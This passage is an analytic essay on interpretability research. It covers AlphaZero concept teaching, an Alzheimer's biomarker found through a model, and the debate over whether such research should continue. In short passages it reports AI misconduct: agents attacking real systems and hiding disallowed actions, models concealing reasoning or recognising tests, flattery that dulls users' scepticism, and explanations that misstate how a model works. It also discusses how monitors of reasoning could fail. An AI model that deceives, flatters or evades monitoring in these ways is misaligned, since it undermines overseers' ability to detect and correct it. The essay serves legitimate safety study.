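Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea often lies behind the preference, such as making the pieces more active, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. The activations z on the preferred line should then score higher than those on a rejected line at every step:

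v·z(preferred) > v·z(rejected).

If the idea is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many directions can satisfy the condition, so the method favours those that use few neurons. In a made-up example with three neurons, the preferred activations exceed the rejected ones by (1, 0, −1) at the first step and by (2, −2, 0) at the second. The direction (1, −1, −1) scores above zero at both steps, but so does (1, 0, 0), which uses only one neuron.

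The team looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so it should score about 61 per cent against the other.

The researchers then filtered the resulting directions for usefulness in teaching, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They collected further positions that fitted each direction and looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the full program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained the student to copy the full program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The student learned more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games, so the selected positions evidently had something in common.

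A second filter removed ideas that people already used. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct each direction. For example, suppose the activations from human games varied only along the first two of three neurons, and those from AlphaZero's games only along the last two. AlphaZero's activations could then reconstruct the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) exactly, while the human ones would miss the 0.8. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would have passed both filters.

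An idea that some players already knew could still pass the second filter if it was missing from the sample of grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, but consider them new partly because AlphaZero applies them in positions where people wouldn't.

### Teaching grandmasters with puzzles

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero chose, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers chose at random which puzzles came first. They did not name or describe the concepts, because chess players often learn from themed puzzles anyway and because explanations generated in words by a system can contain errors.

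| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error, a measure of how much that average might vary by chance, of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which would put the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of 7. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

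It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with grandmasters, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. A control group could have tested this by studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then trying the same final puzzles. The researchers made a similar comparison with their AI student, but the paper describes none with people. They call the human experiment a proof of concept.

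The scores may also leave out some of what the players saw. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea they were trying to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, inviting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

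The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of the four afterwards. In another puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster explained what AlphaZero's move achieved, such as protecting a pawn, but called the plan that followed "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They found statistical links between this concept and familiar ones, such as controlling more space, but these links don't define it. The players could explain individual moves, and perhaps learned to find similar ones, but nobody could state the idea that connected them.

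### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

In one medical case, researchers learned something from a model that they could state in a sentence. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a study of Pleiades, a model that Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente used Pleiades to build a detector for Alzheimer's disease that examines fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. It trained the detector on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

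Goodfire's researchers expected the detector to rely mainly on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Their probes could read both methylation and DNA fragment length from Pleiades' activations, but a probe can't show which one the detector uses. So they trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

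To test this clue, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, at each of 354 places in the genome, and kept the 11 most consistently useful of the 2,478 results. There were about 30 times as many candidate measurements as people, so some were bound to look useful by luck, which made a test on 25 people from a separate study more important. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the kinds of information that earlier work had used.

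| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so fragment length seems to carry some information about the disease. But the intervals overlap too much to establish that length predicts the disease better than methylation does. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the final classifier scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier responds to Alzheimer's and not to damage to the nervous system in general.

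The classifier might also be responding to how the samples were handled. If patients' blood had waited longer in the laboratory than other people's, for instance, the DNA might have broken into shorter pieces. The separate study makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because both studies could have handled patients' samples differently from other people's. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability is useful, says that it has not established a biological mechanism and that tests on larger groups are under way.

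Even if those tests succeed, scientists will have learned where to look but not why fragment length matters. Researchers had already used fragment length to search for early signs of cancer, so somebody might have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire makes the more modest claim that examining a model can help scientists choose which hypotheses to test first. That seems right even if the model's explanation turns out to be wrong, because later experiments will test it.

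### Solutions that physicists can't follow

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, worries about discoveries that people can use but not understand. He predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* in *MIT Technology Review* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles.

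Krenn and Champion (2026) write that AI programs from Krenn's group have designed experiments no human physicist could find, including very sensitive detectors of gravitational waves and ways to produce complex quantum entanglement. Laboratories have carried out many of the programs' experiments, so physicists can check whether a design works by building it, even if they don't understand why it works.

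In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. It would transform science and technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. A description of Huckins's book, posted on The Living Library, raises the question of whether people should still seek such understanding if prediction alone can improve lives, and mentions that AI has already helped paralysed people to speak again. A reliable prediction may well be enough for a patient, but a physicist who wants to know which of the design's principles would work in a different experiment needs more.

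Krenn thinks that new tools, possibly using AI themselves, could break an incomprehensible solution into parts that people can manage. But a physicist who understood every part might still not see how they work together, which is also a problem with labelled neurons.

Kim hopes that people can learn at least some of what networks have learned, and she has redirected her interpretability research towards teaching it. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, meaning what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The chess study therefore needed grandmasters, because AlphaZero's ideas might be only just out of their reach but would probably be far beyond a beginner.

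Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. A physicist who had developed a feel for good detector designs, as the grandmasters may have for AlphaZero's moves, would still have trouble writing a paper about it. According to Newsroom America, Huckins also thinks it is hard to judge how completely the grandmasters understood the ideas. Kim is continuing partly because she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and enjoy understanding it deeply.

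### When the learner can't check the teacher

Schut and colleagues would like future players to be able to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, to find out why it rejected their plans. A language model could also discuss the reasons with them, but it could give false reasons that satisfy the learner.

Developers could cause this by accident if they trained a teaching model on its students' ratings. If 80 per cent of students liked a tidy but false explanation and 40 per cent liked a correct but complicated one, the training would favour the false one. A model can also explain itself wrongly without being trained as a teacher. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an account of its addition that a student would have found clear. It described the method taught in schools, but researchers had traced different paths inside the model.

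Students can catch a false explanation by using it on new cases, though they may need many. If an explanation leads to the right move in 90 per cent of positions, a student who follows it has a 35 per cent chance of solving ten independent puzzles without an error (0.9¹⁰). The grandmasters' scores are informative for the same reason, since they depended on the moves the players found in unfamiliar positions and not on whether the players felt they had understood.

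However, the researchers counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it. That is reasonable in chess, where the program's results against strong opponents show that its moves are good. It wouldn't work for an investigator who wanted to know whether a model was deceiving its users, because she couldn't use the model's answers as the standard. She would need cases in which she already knew the truth, as in the experiments with planted faults.

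The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* relates the chess study to the problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which is finding out what a system knows even when people can't check its answers independently. The chess method has one advantage here because it found directions without anyone first naming the concepts, whereas an ordinary probe needs labelled examples. But it then discarded nearly all of those directions, partly by testing whether a student came to agree with AlphaZero.

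People can therefore sometimes bring their own concepts closer to a machine's, at least in a narrow field where they can check the answers. This could help a safety reviewer if she were able to grasp a model's unfamiliar ideas and had reliable cases to practise on. The grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero had learned, so their success gives little indication of how much of the program's knowledge they could not learn.

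## What would be lost if the research stopped

If researchers stopped studying the insides of AI systems, developers could still test their models, read what the models write and retrain the ones that misbehave. Nobody has run an experiment comparing stopping the research with continuing it, and there is only one AI industry to observe. The evidence about what would be lost therefore consists of forecasts, surveys, trends and analogies, and is weaker than the evidence about individual tools.

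Even the best-known critics of interpretability research don't want it to end. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) writes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that some people should probably work on it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale it down. They are arguing about where additional researchers should work. The next researcher might do more good elsewhere even if the first fifty were indispensable, so some of the critics' arguments for moving people out of the field don't support stopping the research completely.

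### A narrowing window

In June 2026, *Science* published "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They argue that AI is advancing so fast that people may lose the chance to keep it intelligible. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quotes their warning that people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". If they are right, AI systems would be harder to understand after a pause in the research than before it.

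One of Horvitz and West's reasons is that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. If a model chooses a training method, somebody has to work out why, whereas an engineer's colleagues can ask her. Horvitz and West also worry about AI systems that evaluate one another, and about agents whose messages drift away from human language. That drift had not gone far when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's investigators found messages and reasoning in clipped but recognisable English.

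The editorial also describes a growing imbalance in which models can learn what people prefer, and even the fears and need for belonging behind those preferences, while people find the models harder to follow. Pettersen explains the concern that a system built to win engagement or approval could gradually weaken its users' curiosity and scepticism. For example, if a model learned that a particular user stops asking questions once it compliments her on them, it could get fewer awkward questions by complimenting her, and she wouldn't know why she had stopped asking.

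The evidence that curiosity will fade is mixed. Pettersen cites research indicating that people may think less critically about a task when they are very confident in an AI tool, though such tools can encourage reflection under other conditions. Horvitz was more optimistic two years earlier. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he observed that capabilities were emerging faster than understanding, but thought this had stimulated scientific curiosity.

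Some of what Horvitz and West want may not require looking inside a model. Pettersen suggests that people can hold a system to account without understanding every detail, provided they can get answers to certain questions. A company can use its own records to answer who is responsible if a recommendation causes harm and what the developers optimised the system for. But Pettersen also asks what information an assessment was based on, and for a neural network that often can't be answered from outside.

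### Answers first, explanations later

Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology at Harvard, argues in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019) that people should worry about what will happen when AI gets things right as well as when it goes wrong. His *Intellectual Debt* (2019) compares machine learning at its best to a Magic 8-Ball (a toy that answers questions with short, unexplained phrases) whose answers seem consistently right. People who accept such answers without looking for the theory behind them take on what he calls intellectual debt.

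It can be worth taking on intellectual debt, which means using something before anyone can explain how it works. In the 2022 version of *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain gives the example of aspirin, which people took for most of a century before scientists could explain it. The explanation later gave researchers ideas for better painkillers, but patients benefited from aspirin without waiting for it.

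Debts can build on one another, and Zittrain thinks they are doing so quickly in machine learning. Suppose a hospital's model reads scans well but relies partly on a mark that one make of scanner leaves on the image. An insurer trains a second model on those readings, and a city uses the insurer's figures to decide where to build clinics. When the hospital replaces its scanners, its readings, the insurer's figures and the city's plans all go wrong. Tests could reveal that the clinics are in the wrong places, but to fix the error, someone would have to trace it back to the scanner mark.

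The steam engine is a more encouraging precedent for anyone willing to wait. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved on it later in the century. Only in 1824 did Sadi Carnot work out what limits the efficiency of any such engine. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

where T(hot) is the temperature of the steam and T(cold) that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is 21 per cent. With steam at 200°C, it is 38 per cent.

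An engineer who had tested a hundred engines would know which of them was best. Carnot's theory also covered engines nobody had built, and it showed how to raise the limit on efficiency. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, and if one is possible, stopping the research would delay it.

The history also partly supports the critics. Carnot's theory is about heat and temperature, and he didn't need to follow individual molecules to develop it. The theory also did little to prevent boiler explosions. Better boilers, safety valves and inspections did more. But the comparison is least reassuring about time, because more than a century passed between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's theory, and people designed every new engine in that period. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of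 large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI itself.

### The case for working on something else

Segerie argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He points out that researchers usually discover a phenomenon by testing and explain it afterwards. For example, they noticed grokking when a network's test scores suddenly improved, and only then looked for the mechanism. He asked whether there were any counterexamples. Gao and colleagues have since supplied a small one by predicting from a circuit that their model would close long nested lists incorrectly.

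Deception is harder to detect, and Segerie quotes a reason from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that would seize power if it had the chance may never have thought about doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Neither scanning the model's activations nor reading its outputs would reveal a plot, because none would exist yet. This is a reason to test models in situations that might prompt such thoughts, rather than a reason to prefer other methods of monitoring over interpretability.

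In a reply to the essay, Hubinger wrote that he thought the alternatives were even harder. He was particularly doubtful about monitoring written reasoning, because a model need not write its deception down legibly. Segerie was more hopeful, because he expected the first AI systems capable of a dangerous plan to need written reasoning to work it out. He put the chance that models' thoughts would be readable in this way at about 60 per cent, whereas the person who proposed this hypothesis had put it at 20 per cent.

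Recent models have moved in the direction Hubinger feared. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor. Companies could still take the steps Segerie recommended to keep reasoning readable, but relying on written reasoning instead of looking inside models is riskier now than it was in 2023.

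His objection about priorities is more convincing. Fully understanding a technology doesn't make it safe, since physicists know exactly how atomic bombs work. Several of the disasters people fear from AI involve no deception, and better coordination between companies and governments might prevent more of them. Yet in June 2023, 14 of the 16 end-of-course projects at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were about interpretability. The organisation Apart Research drew about three times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its others. These figures also suggest that newcomers to AI safety, at least, were still curious about how models work inside.

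An organiser of ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, so they don't show what the participants went on to do. Richard Ngo, who wrote the most popular reply, agreed that junior researchers probably put too much weight on interpretability, but he rejected Segerie's way of judging it. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie answered that people could defend any line of research in the same way.

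Segerie is right that the possibility of unforeseen discoveries can't show how many people should work on interpretability, but it is a better argument for having at least someone work on it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a similar point about people who would rather improve models first and wait for deeper theories. Waiting may be reasonable for them, but they should hope that someone else is doing the research now.

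In a later review of his essay, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were no longer correct. He had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. His view of what the field should prioritise had not changed. Sparse autoencoders then did poorly in the 2025 comparisons, which weakened one of his two main reasons for optimism.

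### What the record of failure covers

Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on a series of tools that caused excitement and then disappointed. One was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers, so the maps could not have depended much on what those layers had learned. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text.

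Larger models brought further problems. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of parts that seemed to perform one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts did worse, so the explanation was at best incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

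That criticism was too harsh even in May 2025, when they wrote it, because Anthropic had already changed a model's answers by swapping Texas features for California ones. But they were right that the research had produced little of practical use.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should begin with larger patterns, just as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which they credit with making models more honest and more resistant to attacks. This method requires access to a model's activations, as did the simple probes that recognised harmful requests almost perfectly in Google DeepMind's test. If all research on the insides of models stopped, people would lose the methods these critics prefer as well as the ones they criticise.

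*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to sceptics who think the task is impossible in principle. It accepts that nobody may be able to tell deception from harmless randomness in the weights of every conceivable network, but argues that learnable networks are a special class in which researchers may be able to rule out such deception. Suppose a network misbehaves only when it receives one particular 20-digit number, and stores that number in encrypted form so that no inspection would reveal it. Ordinary training proceeds by small improvements, and a network with 19 of the digits right would do no better than one with none. Training is therefore unlikely to produce such a network unless somebody puts the number in the training data.

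The field is also changing in a way that resembles a partial stop. Google DeepMind's team gave up on nearly complete reverse engineering in 2025, and Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

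*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that practical goals can crowd out understanding. Teams that judge their tools against simple methods will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. If so, the research could stay well staffed and well funded while losing the part that might lead to a general theory. Lindsey's account gives some reason to doubt this, since the team it describes still does basic research on how models think and generalise. The risk would be easier to judge in a few years, by whether anyone still publishes explanations that have no immediate use.

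### Whether insight makes AI more powerful

Stopping the research would have one clear benefit if interpretability helped developers build more powerful systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists capability gains among the field's risks, and Segerie gives two examples. One is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Okafor" has already appeared, they help the model write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". Segerie says understanding them led to better architectures. The other example is the logit lens. Engineers have used a very similar method to make models run faster.

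Segerie expects such uses to come more easily than safety benefits, because developers can measure speed but have no clear measure of safety. He also cites Nate Soares, who encourages researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, so the disagreement can be stated in months. If a year of interpretability research brings adequate tools 12 months closer and dangerous systems one month closer, the tools gain 11 months. If it brings the tools two months closer and the systems six, the tools lose four months. Nobody has measured either effect. Segerie's examples show that the research brings dangerous systems somewhat closer, but not that it speeds them up more than it speeds up the tools.

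If only safety researchers stopped, companies could still study their networks to make them faster and cheaper, which is the use Segerie fears. A stop would reduce this danger only if it applied to everyone, and such a rule would be very hard to enforce because anyone with a model's weights can record its activations.

Some supporters see information about a model's capabilities as a benefit in itself. A commenter on Segerie's essay mentions a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it represented the state of the board, so it had learned more than statistics about which moves follow which. Regulators who knew what a model had learned could prepare for abilities it had not yet shown. The same discovery might interest a competitor, which is why the review calls such research dual-use.

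### The target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose faults even in very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the tools might come years too late.

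In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a more modest goal. It committed to using interpretability in its safety assessments by 1 October, and to aiming for information that behavioural tests alone would not provide. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records "high confidence" in the other parts of the assessments but only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability part. One worry was that there might not be enough time to examine a new model before its release.

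On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which goals would help most with alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. This is progress from 2024, when researchers were mostly cataloguing features. But the company did not say how many problems interpretability had revealed that other tests had missed.

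Nobody can confirm that a tool detects "most" problems in a real model without knowing how many there are. The nearest substitute is to test the tool on a model with planted faults, and results in those tests fall well short of the target. Even with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's auditing agent usually missed the hidden aim when it had no access to the training data. The public evidence at the end of 2026 does not suggest that the target is close.

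The work can be useful even if it misses its target. Lindsey reports that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances influenced its decision. METR had to answer similar questions about OpenAI's agents from transcripts alone. Because Lindsey leads this work, outside investigators would be better placed to judge how much his team's methods add.

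In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in being optimistic. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean would, if true, support that optimism, but Nanda doubts that explaining neurons would guarantee a complete understanding.

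AI researchers in general have been less hopeful. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Only about 20 per cent thought this more likely than not. The question was about ordinary users, but a specialist with access to the weights might learn more.

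About 70 per cent of respondents to the same survey thought safety research should have a higher priority. The figure covers safety research as a whole, so it can't show how they would rank interpretability against testing or governance, but it does suggest that few of them would want the research to stop.

### Letting AI systems do the research

Developers could also continue the research but give most of it to AI systems. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and audit other models, and they have helped METR read its transcripts. Chris Olah, whom Segerie quotes, has said that current approaches may prove insufficient and that interpretability "may need to rely on AI automation". Automation would deal with the shortage of time, since an AI system can examine a million neurons, far more than a person could.

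One commenter on Segerie's essay fears an endless chain of interpretation. If the explanation of a very complex model is itself too complex to follow, people will need an AI system to interpret it, and perhaps another to interpret that system's output. A person might eventually read that the model shows no sign of deception, but her reasons for believing this would depend on every system in the chain.

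Random checks would give only limited assurance. Suppose an AI system labels a million neurons, and a person checks 300 of the labels at random and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, which still allows up to about 10,000 errors. This assumes that the errors are scattered at random among labels she can judge. If the labelling system shared a fault with the model it was labelling, its mistakes might be concentrated in the neurons that mattered most.

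A person can check some explanations without following how the AI system found them. Suppose the system reports that a certain group of neurons makes a model conceal failed tests. She can ask it to predict what the model will do in 200 new tasks with those neurons switched off, then run them. If she chooses the tasks herself after the system has committed to its explanation, it can't pick tasks that favor that explanation. Successful predictions would give her good reason to use the explanation for similar tasks, even if she could never have discovered it herself.

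She could still predict the model to some extent and repeat an account of its mechanism, but she would have learned little of the AI system's skill at finding mechanisms. That may be acceptable for one investigator, but if everyone worked this way, there might eventually be nobody who could design a good test or recognise a suspicious explanation. Companies could guard against this by having people redo some of the work by hand. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each circuit in their sparse models, so one person could repeat roughly 200 such analyses a year, though ordinary models would take far longer.

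This course also makes the worry about capabilities more serious. Segerie argues that an AI system able to rewrite GPT-4 as clear, modular code would already exceed human intelligence, and that the readable version would be much easier to improve. A system that could fully explain its successors might therefore also know how to make them more powerful. People would need to control how it used that knowledge before they could benefit from its explanations.

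### The two courses side by side

The table shows what people could do if they relied only on behaviour, written reasoning and retraining, and what more they could do if the research continued at roughly its present quality.

| Purpose | If the research stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers can still question models, search for failures with varied prompts and read written reasoning. They would find it hard to tell when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. | Probes can check every response cheaply, and other tools sometimes reveal unspoken reasoning. A search that finds nothing is still weak evidence of safety. |
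| Repair | Developers can retrain a model and test whether the fault returns. They have to guess which other situations share its cause. | Developers can sometimes find a representation behind several faults and check whether retraining has weakened it. |
| Forecast | People can estimate average performance, and how often a model will give harmful answers of a kind they have specified. | Researchers can occasionally predict an untested error from a mechanism. So far the clearest cases come from small models. |
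| Teach | People can study a machine's answers and moves, as chess players already do. | Researchers can select examples that share an unfamiliar idea, or find clues for scientists to test. |

For most of these purposes, the research currently adds less than the methods that would remain without it. For instance, training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired OpenAI's misaligned models, and this would have worked even if nobody had found the "toxic persona" feature. But relying on the methods in the middle column assumes that models will keep writing readable reasoning and will behave in tests much as they do in use. Both assumptions have weakened during 2026. If they fail, developers who had stopped the research would have to rebuild its tools and train new specialists when they most needed them.
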